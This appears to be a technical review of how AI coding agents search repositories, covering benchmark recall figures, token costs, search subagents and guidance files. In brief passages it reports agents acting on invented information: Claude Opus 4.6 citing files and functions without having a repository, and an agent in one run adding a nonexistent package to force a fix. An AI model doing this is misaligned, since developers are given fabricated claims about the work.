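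The relevant lines are therefore the ones that successful agents read. Each issue has 1,578 of them on average, spread over 4.3 files, although the developers' patches changed only 1.4 files on average. If every successful run printed a whole file, all of that file's lines could count as relevant.

The table shows how well some of the systems found this code. All the agents, including Claude Code, used GPT-5.4. For the last column, another agent attempted to fix 150 issues, seeing only the code that a system had returned. The column averages the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

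| System | Relevant files found | Relevant lines found | Issues resolved with only this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 48.0% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 50.3% |
| OpenHands | 65% | 18% | 47.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64% | 15% | 50.0% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 59.3% |
| BM25 | 8% | 2% | 12.7% |
| All the relevant code | 92% | 95% | 59.7% |

(The last row falls short of 100% because some issues have more than five relevant sections.)

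An agent could have covered most of the lines with five sections, but only if each was over 300 lines long. The general agents usually returned much less. CoSIL, a research system that follows links in a graph of the code, scored 79% partly by returning whole files.

The scikit-learn bug shows how a good answer can get a low score. Claude Code returned the whole of `fowlkes_mallows_score`, including the faulty line, but this covered 58% of the 26 lines the benchmark counts as relevant. The 11 lines it missed come after the end of the function.

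The repair results also suggest that most of the missing lines weren't essential. The agents' selections included less than a fifth of the relevant lines but still led to fixes for 41–50% of the issues, compared with about 60% for the complete set.

Losing whole sections does more damage. When the researchers removed some of the relevant sections from a set of easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low until between half and three-quarters of those sections were visible. Above that level, adding irrelevant code made little difference, which favours reading too much over too little. The agents did better on these issues with no code at all than with a quarter of the relevant sections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were answering from memory when they saw no code, and that seeing a few fragments interfered with this.

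*ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of how often agents miss the right lines, because it asked them to name the places that needed editing. The agents named 75% of the files that the developers had changed but only 48% of the lines, and 43% of the lines they named were ones the developers had changed. Some of the other lines may have been reasonable places for a different fix. Even after finding the right file, an agent has to choose between several functions that could each be the cause, as *RepoNav* (2026) points out.

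### How much of the needed code do agents read?

*ContextBench* (2026) relies on developers instead of successful runs to decide which code an agent needs. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the reference patch and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on. To check a selection, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and let it try about five times to write a patch that passed the tests. A second developer then removed anything unnecessary. The remaining code averages about 460 lines per task.

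Precision and recall, which Qin and Xie applied to whole files, work the same way for lines. Suppose a fix depends on 400 lines, and an agent retrieves 800 lines that include 240 of them:

recall = 240 ÷ 400 = 60%

precision = 240 ÷ 800 = 30%

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.40

This agent missed 160 lines it needed and retrieved 560 it didn't need. GPT-5's averages were close to these. The table shows results for four models from 2025, all using mini-SWE-agent on 500 of the tasks.

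| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | F1, lines | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 0.34 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 0.33 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 0.31 | 36.4% |

GPT-5's F1 is 0.31 instead of 0.40, probably because the researchers calculated F1 for each task and then averaged the scores. An agent that reads far too much on one task and far too little on another gets a low F1 on both, even if its average precision and recall look reasonable.

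The two models that found more of the needed lines also resolved more tasks, although they retrieved more irrelevant code. This agrees with the *SWE-Explore* result that missing code does more harm than extra code. But with only four models compared, those two could have resolved more tasks because of their greater general ability.

These recall figures are much higher than 14–19%, mainly because *ContextBench* doesn't limit an agent to five sections and has fewer lines to find, since its developers removed code that wasn't needed.

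More elaborate agent programs didn't find more of the code. Of five programs the researchers ran with GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent, which uses only a shell, had the highest recall for lines. Agentless had a higher F1 for lines, at 0.376, but the researchers seem to have calculated it differently from the others, because it exactly matches the F1 computed from Agentless's average precision and recall.

### Code that agents read but do not use

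*ContextBench* required each agent to list the code it considered essential before submitting a patch, then compared this list with the code the agent had retrieved. By this measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 18% and 20% of what they had found, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 dropped 43% and 44%.

The researchers conclude that agents often find the right code and then fail to use it. They may be right, but a list written by the model is weak evidence of what influenced its patch, because the model could omit a function it used or include one it ignored. Qin and Xie offer more direct evidence. When they gave GPT-5.5 the correct files at the start, the agent's final selection of files still scored an F1 of only 0.63, although a limit of three files may have lowered the score.

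If an agent has to cite a file and line for each claim, a developer can quickly check its diagnosis. A harness could also compare the citations with the record of what the agent opened and reject any that point to code it never read. This would catch invented references but not a misreading of the right lines. Without such a comparison, a citation proves little, because Claude Opus 4.6 readily named files and functions in *Code-QA-Bench* when it had no repository at all. There is no evidence yet that requiring citations makes diagnoses more accurate. *ContextBench* required its list from every agent, so it didn't test what happened without it.

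Another common precaution is to tell the model to open code before describing it. This should prevent answers from memory, such as GPT-5.2's outdated version of Django's login method. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this instruction for diagnosing bugs. The nearest evidence is Vercel's test with documentation, in which an instruction to open the files raised the pass rate. Opening a file doesn't ensure that the agent understands it, so the instruction wouldn't prevent the failures in this section.

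### Accepting the first plausible cause

TRAE's failed patch for Django's time zones changed code that could plausibly have caused the bug, but not the function at fault. Running an agent again may not catch such a mistake, because the new run starts from the same issue and can be misled in the same way.

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) describes an issue that named `message.py` as the likely location of a bug whose cause was in `utils.py`. Repeated runs concentrated on `message.py` and produced a patch that didn't fix the cause. The usual way to choose between several patches is to discard those that break existing tests and then take a majority vote. That would not have helped, because a majority vote selects the wrong patch if most runs make the same mistake.

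SWE-Replay tries to make the runs less alike. It starts about half of them from scratch. For the others, it returns to a step in the middle of an earlier run and lets the agent continue differently. To choose the step, it takes these measures:

1. It discards earlier runs whose patches broke existing tests.
2. It groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had already explored, and favours groups with few steps in them.
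3. Within a group, it favours steps at which the model wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these were difficult decisions.

In the `message.py` case, this led the agent to `utils.py` and a correct fix. Across SWE-bench Verified, agents visited more of the files they would otherwise rarely open.

Varying the search raised resolve rates only slightly for the stronger models. Using mini-SWE-agent with ten runs per issue, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 58.0% to 60.2%, which the paper reports as a 3.8% improvement, measured relative to the starting score. Gemini 3 Pro went from 75.4% to 75.6%, or one more issue out of 500. The largest gain was on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python, where the small model Devstral Small 2 rose from 31% to 38%. Returning to the same wrong file is a problem, but varying the search fixed very few of the issues that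 a strong model still failed to resolve on SWE-bench Verified.

Existing tests can't reliably expose a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They catch a patch that breaks something else, but they usually passed before anyone reported the bug, so they would also pass if the agent changed nothing. Li, Jin and colleagues gave agents the right command and the list of existing tests that had to keep passing, and the share of bugs they resolved rose by only 6 percentage points. Without this help, agents ran all the related tests correctly in 52% of cases, missed every related test in 17%, and couldn't work out how to run the project in another 13.5%.

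Stopping too early can also leave a fix incomplete. In the Kubernetes experiment, agents repaired the main fault but missed related changes. Existing tests may not catch this if they don't cover the code the agent missed.

### When the issue or the documentation is wrong

People who report bugs often guess at the cause, and the guess can be wrong, as with `message.py`. Comments and documentation can also be wrong, as with scikit-learn's page on `RidgeClassifierCV` and the help page that misled the agent working on Siphon.

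*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to misleading information during a task. The researchers ran agents in several environments, including SWE-bench, and stopped each run just before a point where the agent was likely to go wrong. They gave different models the same record of the run and asked for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the action fitted the evidence or relied on something the evidence contradicted or didn't contain.

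Two of the settings are relevant to debugging. In one, the instructions are ambiguous, incomplete or misleading, and the agent can discover this only by examining its environment. In the other, the record contains an earlier mistake and feedback that reveals it. The table shows how often models acted on false or invented information.

| Model | Faulty instructions | Earlier mistake in the record |
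|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.1% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 31.1% |

Agents that search can still misdiagnose bugs because their early errors stay in the context window. If an agent has already picked the wrong function, an error message may not be enough to correct it. In one SWE-bench run, an agent tried to force a fix by adding a package that doesn't exist.

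These rates can't be used to estimate how often current agents misdiagnose bugs, because the models are old, the researchers chose situations that were likely to cause errors, and both settings mix coding tasks with tasks on websites. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of a sample of 160 cases. *MIRAGE-Bench* doesn't separately measure how often false comments or documentation in a codebase mislead an agent. The remedy in each case is to compare the claim with the code and, where possible, run the code to see which is right.

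### Bugs that show only when the program runs

Some faults are hard to see by reading the code, such as a calculation that goes wrong only for large numbers or two processes that interfere only when they run at the same time. Raghavendra and colleagues found in *SWE Atlas* that the most common weakness in the Claude models' failed answers was a lack of evidence from running the program.

When a program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error, with the file and line of each. To measure how much stack traces help agents, Li, Jin and colleagues ran the benchmarks' hidden tests on the faulty code and gave agents the resulting traces and the code around each call, after removing anything that would have revealed the tests. Agents then resolved 39.8% of bugs, up from 23.2%.

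However, only 281 of the 1,243 tasks produced an error trace that reached the project's own code. In many of the others, the program returned a wrong result without crashing. For these, the researchers recorded the calls that led to the code the developers later changed, so the trace also revealed its location.

On SWE-bench-Live, GPT-5 resolved 64.0% of the tasks with a real error trace and 39.9% of those with the substitute. The researchers take this to mean that real traces are much more useful. But the two groups contain different bugs, and a crash is often easier to diagnose than a wrong number. Without a separate baseline for each group, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the trace.

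A debugger should be most useful for these silent failures, because it can pause the program and show the value of each variable. A stack trace shows which functions ran, but usually not where a number first went wrong. No agent in these experiments had an interactive debugger, so the results provide no evidence on whether one would improve diagnoses. An agent can get some of the same information by adding print statements and running the code again.

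### What is the right location worth?

If searching were the main difficulty, telling an agent exactly where to make the change should solve most of the problem. Li, Jin and colleagues tested this by adding one piece of correct information at a time to SWE-agent's prompt and telling it to trust that information completely. The agent had up to 120 steps to find everything else. The table shows its resolve rates for bugs across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro.

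| Information provided | Resolve rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | |
| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% | +6.0 points |
| Files and lines to change | 37.1% | +13.9 points |
| Functions that the developers' fix uses | 37.7% | +14.5 points |
| Calls that lead to the fault | 39.8% | +16.6 points |
| Test that reproduces the bug | 67.3% | +44.1 points |

Knowing the exact location helped agents less than a third as much as having a test that reproduces the bug. Such a test shows what the program should do, and the agent can run it after each attempt. It also makes searching easier. Across all types of task, agents with the test opened an average of 4.4 files, compared with 8.0 without it, and ran fewer than half as many test commands.

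The comparison favours showing agents the test, because the same test decides whether the patch passes. If a hidden test requires a particular function name, as in the `get_annotation` task, an agent can learn the name from the test but not from finding the right line. The researchers looked for patches that merely satisfied the tests and found none. They also replaced the tests with a written summary of the required behaviour, which reduced the benefit by only about 4%. They conclude that the benefit comes from clearer requirements rather than leaked details. But the summary was also based on the hidden tests, so it could still contain requirements that nobody could have worked out from the issue.

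A perfect search could find the correct location for a fix, and perhaps the sequence of calls, but not a requirement that isn't written anywhere in the repository. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 resolved 34.1% when it had the location and the sequence of calls, and 80.0% when it had the location and the test. With all five kinds of information, each model resolved at least 97% of the tasks in every benchmark it was tested on, so the models could write nearly all of the fixes once they knew what to change and what the result should be.

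Familiarity with a library also affects these results. Telling the agent which functions to use helped less than telling it the location on SWE-bench Verified, but more on the newer benchmarks. The researchers attribute the difference to models already knowing Django, SymPy and Matplotlib.

In practice, an agent has to write its own reproduction test. In an experiment on 100 tasks from each benchmark, one model gathered a piece of information and another used it to fix the bug. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reproduction test without having seen the hidden tests, and GPT-5 made the fix, the resolve rate rose by 19 to 28 points over GPT-5 alone. When Claude supplied the location instead, the rate rose by 6 to 8 points.

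But the benefit came mostly from using a stronger model to write the test. When the same weaker model did both jobs, no kind of information raised the resolve rate by more than 4 points. Telling an agent to reproduce the bug first may therefore change little, especially since many agents already try to.

The tests that agents wrote were often incomplete. Only 20.5% fully reproduced the problem, while 55.5% missed some of the cases that the developers' tests covered. Another 12.5% failed to reproduce the bug at all, and in the other 11.5% the agent couldn't work out how to run the project. An agent that passes its own test may have fixed only the case it tested, so developers who know of other failing inputs should include them in the bug report.

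## What does searching cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

Developers pay for language models by the token, and an agent's search uses many more tokens than the code it reads contains. Most of those tokens are repeats, as in the Kubernetes experiment, because the harness has to resend the whole conversation with every call to the model.

### The price of a 40-turn search

Suppose the first call sends *s* tokens of instructions and issue text, and each turn adds *k* tokens, counting both the model's command and the result. Over *n* turns, the harness sends:

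total = s + (s + k) + (s + 2k) + … + (s + (n − 1)k) = ns + k × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. If *s* is 10,000 and *k* is 2,000, a 40-turn search sends 1.96 million tokens, although only 88,000 of them are new. An 80-turn search sends 7.12 million, or 3.6 times as many. Agents often took about twice as many actions in Chen and colleagues' renamed repositories, so searching unfamiliar code can more than double the number of tokens sent.

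To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, model companies can store the processed version in a cache and charge less to reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, which makes it $10 per million here. If the model writes 400 tokens per turn, the 40-turn search costs:

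| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| New text | $0.70 | $0.88 |
| Earlier text sent again | $14.98 | $0.37 |
| Text the model writes | $0.64 | $0.64 |
| Total | $16.32 | $1.89 |

TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* page lists the same prices for OpenAI's model, except that cached text costs $0.40 per million tokens, so the search would cost $2.27. Answering directly, with one call and a 1,000-token answer, would cost about $0.12 with either model.

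Real runs are similar in size. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 45 tool calls and 1.7 million tokens per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. At the full input price of $3 per million tokens, they would cost over $5, but the average task cost $0.67.

Resending text adds less to the cost of a search than it did a few months ago. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut the price of reusing processed (cached) text by 75%. In this example, when cached text cost a tenth of the input price, resending old text cost as much as adding new text after about 25 turns. At Fable 5.2's prices, that takes about 100 turns.

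The savings depend on the cache staying valid. If a slow test suite or a break pauses the search for more than five minutes, the harness may have to cache the whole conversation again, which would add about $0.84 near the end of the 40-turn search. Very long searches can also cost more per token. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles for requests above 272,000 tokens, a length this search would reach after about 130 turns.

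Shortening old results can raise the bill, because a cache can only reuse the text before the first change. SWE-agent shortens every result except the last five, so on each turn the harness would cache roughly the last 10,000 tokens again, for $0.10. Keeping everything would cost less than $0.04 per turn, even at turn 40. Removing old text may still improve accuracy. Daniel Vaughan's *FastContext* (2026) cites an experiment by Lodha and colleagues in which agents completed 71% of tasks with their full history and 91.6% with a pruned one.

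### Fewer turns, not faster searches

Speeding up the search program hardly shortens a run. Entire replaced ripgrep with an indexed tool that cut the median search time from 14.7 to 1.7 milliseconds. Across 60 tasks, the average run went from 38.6 to 37.0 seconds, and in a second comparison the difference disappeared. With ripgrep, running tools took 0.4% of the time, and the agent spent nearly all the rest waiting for the model.

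Better search results could save more by making some searches unnecessary. Entire built a search tool that lists definitions first, puts source files ahead of tests and trims the output. Agents using it made 10% fewer searches, and the average cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.37. But they made slightly more tool calls overall, and costs varied so much between tasks that the saving could be due to chance.

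An agent can also save money by stopping sooner. The last turns send the most text, so dropping the final ten turns of the 40-turn search would remove a quarter of the turns but 40% of the tokens sent. *JET* (2026) describes how to train agents to stop exploring code once they have enough information to answer a question about it. But an agent can stop too soon, as happened when agents left some of the Kubernetes fixes incomplete.

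A third approach is to run several searches in each turn. An agent investigating the scikit-learn bug could search for `RidgeClassifierCV` and `store_cv_values` at the same time, because neither search depends on the other's result. It would still need those results before choosing which constructor to open.

### SWE-grep

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, trained two models to search in this way. In Cognition's products, agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn gathering context, according to Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*. (A "turn" here seems to mean all the work on one user message. They don't say whether the 60% refers to time or tokens.)

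SWE-grep is a separate agent that the main agent can call. It has at most four turns. In each of the first three, it can run up to eight searches or file reads at once, and in the fourth it returns a list of files and line ranges. The researchers cut the number of turns from six to four without losing accuracy by raising the limit on parallel calls from four to eight.

Cognition trained SWE-grep by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same search several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. The score is the average of two weighted F1 scores, one for files and one for lines:

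weighted F1 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

This formula weights precision more heavily than recall. An answer with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.44. Ordinary F1 would give both 0.53.

The model learned to make more parallel calls without a specific reward for it. Small models quickly reached the maximum number of parallel calls but wasted calls on repeated searches, so the researchers adjusted the training to teach them to use a few calls well first.

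Pan and colleagues favoured precision because they found that irrelevant code did more harm than missing code. *SWE-Explore* and *ContextBench* suggested that missing code did more harm. The results may differ because Cognition's main agent can search again if something is missing, while the repair agent in *SWE-Explore* could see only the code it received.

Cognition reports that SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini match or beat leading general models at finding code and are about ten times as fast. These are the developer's own figures, from a private set of its hardest bug reports and internal tests. Every model was limited to four turns of up to eight parallel calls, which put the general models at a disadvantage because Cognition had trained SWE-grep for that format. Some of the speed also comes from hardware. SWE-grep-mini produces over 2,800 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, compared with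 140 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

In a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved as many difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks with SWE-grep as without it, and took less time. According to Devin's *Fast Context* documentation, Cognition still uses both models in its desktop product, and the search is up to 20 times faster than ordinary agentic search.

### FastContext

Microsoft researchers published more detailed results for a similar system in *FastContext* (2026). They first measured GPT-5.4's runs to see how much searching could be handed over. Reading and searching took up 56.2% of the turns with tool calls and 46.5% of the tokens, according to Hugging Face's *FastContext 1.0 4B SFT*, a copy of Microsoft's description of the model.

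The smaller FastContext model has 4 billion parameters. It learned first by imitating 2,954 examples produced with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then by reinforcement learning on 400 tasks. The reward combined F1 scores for files and lines, a bonus for running three to six calls at once, and a penalty for returning nothing or more than 20 locations.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4 as the main agent. Each cell gives the score, then the average number of tokens the main agent used.

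| | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search agent | 71.7% / 457,000 | 46.0% / 818,000 | 81.3 / 418,000 |
| With the 4B FastContext model | 74.7% / 338,000 | 48.5% / 701,000 | 82.0 / 210,000 |

The gains in accuracy are small: three points on SWE-bench Multilingual is nine tasks out of 300. But this model also raised the scores of two other main agents on all three benchmarks, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. Across the nine combinations of main agent and benchmark, the main agent used between 9% and 50% fewer tokens. The published table doesn't include the larger maximums given in the abstract, a 5.5% gain in resolve rate and 60% fewer tokens. One version of FastContext also lowered Kimi K2.6's score by a point, although according to the description it improved accuracy for every main agent and benchmark.

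Much of the benefit may come from giving the search to a separate agent rather than from specially training that agent. Daniel Vaughan reports that when GPT-5.4 acted as its own search agent, it resolved 73.3% of the Multilingual tasks and the main agent used 379,000 tokens. The trained model's lead over this version is about four tasks, which is weak support for Vaughan's conclusion that a small specialist model explores code better than a frontier model.

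Microsoft removed FastContext from Hugging Face and GitHub about two weeks after releasing it, according to a notice posted with a preserved copy on Hugging Face. The licence allows others to keep distributing it.

### What a separate search agent saves

A separate search agent has its own context window. Its failed searches and irrelevant files stay there, and the main agent receives only the answer.

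Suppose the first 20 turns of the 40-turn search go to finding code, and a search agent does this part and returns 3,000 tokens of relevant code. The main agent then sends about 650,000 tokens, a third of the original number. The search agent sends another 580,000, but the total still falls by more than a third because the later turns no longer include the results of the first 20.

However, this saves almost no money if both agents use Fable 5.2. The total falls only from $1.89 to $1.87, because caching already makes repeated text cheap. If Claude Haiku 4.5 does the searching at Anthropic's listed prices, the total falls to $1.12. The token savings for FastContext leave out the search agent's own tokens, so they don't show how much money a developer would save.

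The main agent also depends on the search agent's judgement. If the search agent returns only the wrong function, the main agent may never see the right one. Nor does the main agent see which searches found nothing, although a missing function or message can be a clue, as in the `gh pr checks` bug. FastContext's training may make omissions more likely, because its reward was based on the code that developers had changed, not on the surrounding code that a fix may depend on.

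Returning a written summary would leave out even more. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), a model could answer 60% of questions from source code but only about 9% from summaries of it. The result was the same whether a frontier model or a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. Pan and colleagues also worried that a fast model's summary could contain a wrong conclusion and mislead the main agent, which is one reason SWE-grep returns line ranges instead.

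Some search agents have instructions not to rely on memory. The prompt in *CodeScout* (2026), another system trained by reinforcement learning, tells the model not to guess where files are and to check their contents before including them.

### Guidance files

An agent that starts each session from scratch may repeat the same searches. To avoid this, developers can record what it needs to know about a project in a file such as `AGENTS.md`. This is a middle ground between memory and search, since the agent doesn't have to find the information again but someone has to keep the file correct.

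According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Codex combines these files from the project's top folder down to the one it is working in. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe add guidance from deeper folders only when the agent reads a file there, which keeps irrelevant instructions out of the context window.

Sending a 750-token guidance file would add only about one cent to the 40-turn search. The larger cost comes from the agent following the file's instructions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents followed the instructions in these files, ran more tests and read more files, but repository overviews didn't help them reach the right file sooner.

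Studies disagree on whether repository guidance files help overall. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) describes one study in which files written by a model lowered resolve rates by about 3%. In another, carefully prepared files cut running time by 28.6%, but the researchers didn't measure whether the code was correct.

Shepard and Albrecht's own method improves a guidance file by testing it on invented bugs:

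1. A model invents ten bugs for the repository.
2. It tries to fix each one using the current guidance.
3. It judges each attempt and suggests changes to the guidance.
4. It combines the suggestions, and a program makes up to five changes while keeping the file under 3,000 characters.

The process repeats three to five times, which takes about 100 model calls per repository. The researchers tested the results with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, running all 500 tasks four times. The standard guidance in the table combines a summary of the project's structure with general debugging advice.

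| Guidance | Resolve rate | Patches that could be tested | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 41.7% | 61.0% |
| Standard | 28.3% | 50.6% | 56.0% |
| Refined | 33.0% | 56.2% | 58.6% |

The refined guidance helped the agent produce more usable patches, but those patches were no more likely to be correct. Shepard and Albrecht think the guidance helped the agent find the right files. The increase in usable patches is weak evidence for this, because a patch to the wrong file can usually still be applied and tested. The guidance for Django names two test files that don't exist, `django/core/tests/test_checks.py` and `django/db/backends/sqlite3/tests/test_schema.py`. The model wrote the guidance without tools, so nothing made it check the paths. Nearly half of the lines added to the guidance describe how to work, such as reproducing the bug first, and these may have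 helped more than the facts about the code.

The agent with refined guidance used 56% more input tokens and resolved 29% more issues, so each resolved issue took about 21% more input tokens. The agent also needed enough steps to follow the guidance. When limited to 50, it resolved 23.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.8% with the standard guidance, though the researchers ran this comparison only once.

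Guidance that helps one model can make another perform worse. Nemotron 3 Nano resolved 28.4% of the tasks with no guidance and 13.2% with the guidance refined for Qwen. It often described what it would do instead of running commands.

### Notes from earlier tasks

An agent can also save notes on problems it has already solved. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work on 1,100 tasks and kept the last paragraph of each run as a note. The notes averaged 217 tokens. They then gave agents 376 related tasks, with and without the relevant notes.

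| Agent's model | Resolve rate | Average tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7% → 23.4% | 1.70 → 1.35 million | $0.67 → $0.55 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6% → 23.9% | 0.86 → 0.72 million | $0.31 → $0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2% → 21.5% | 2.33 → 1.67 million | $0.33 → $0.18 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4% → 19.4% | 1.93 → 1.67 million | $0.58 → $0.48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7% → 22.1% | 1.62 → 1.23 million | $0.65 → $0.46 |

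When given notes from earlier related tasks, all five models resolved more tasks at a lower cost. But the researchers chose the right notes in advance, and a real agent would have to choose its own. Unfiltered or badly chosen notes helped little or made results worse. At least 88 of the related tasks also shared a pull request with an earlier task, so a note could describe much of the fix.

Notes are most useful for information that isn't in the code. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested this with tasks that depend on something from an earlier session, such as a reviewer's request to use a particular marker in one module. The agent passed 21 of 180 attempts without notes, 82 with a word-for-word record of earlier events, and 83 with a system that also organised the information. It passed 97 with the commercial memory service Mem0, set to store the original text, but the results don't show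 that Mem0 was better than the simple record. Singh designed the tasks to be nearly impossible without notes, so the gains would be smaller in ordinary work.

Saved notes can become outdated, like a model's memory of a codebase. In an earlier round of Singh's tests, automatic checks found agents using outdated information in 20% of 3,780 cases. A note might describe a design that developers have since replaced, or attribute a random test failure to a bug. An agent that trusts such a note may search less but get the wrong answer.

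For facts about code, a note can include the file path and the commit (the recorded version of the project) that the agent was reading. Before relying on a note about scikit-learn's ridge models, for example, an agent could run:

```
$ git diff --stat <commit> -- sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py
```

If the command prints nothing, the file hasn't changed since the agent wrote the note. If developers have renamed it to `_ridge.py`, the output will show that the old file is gone, and the agent can then search again. This check can't verify notes about a reviewer's preference or a decision made in a meeting, so those notes need a date and the name of someone who can confirm them.
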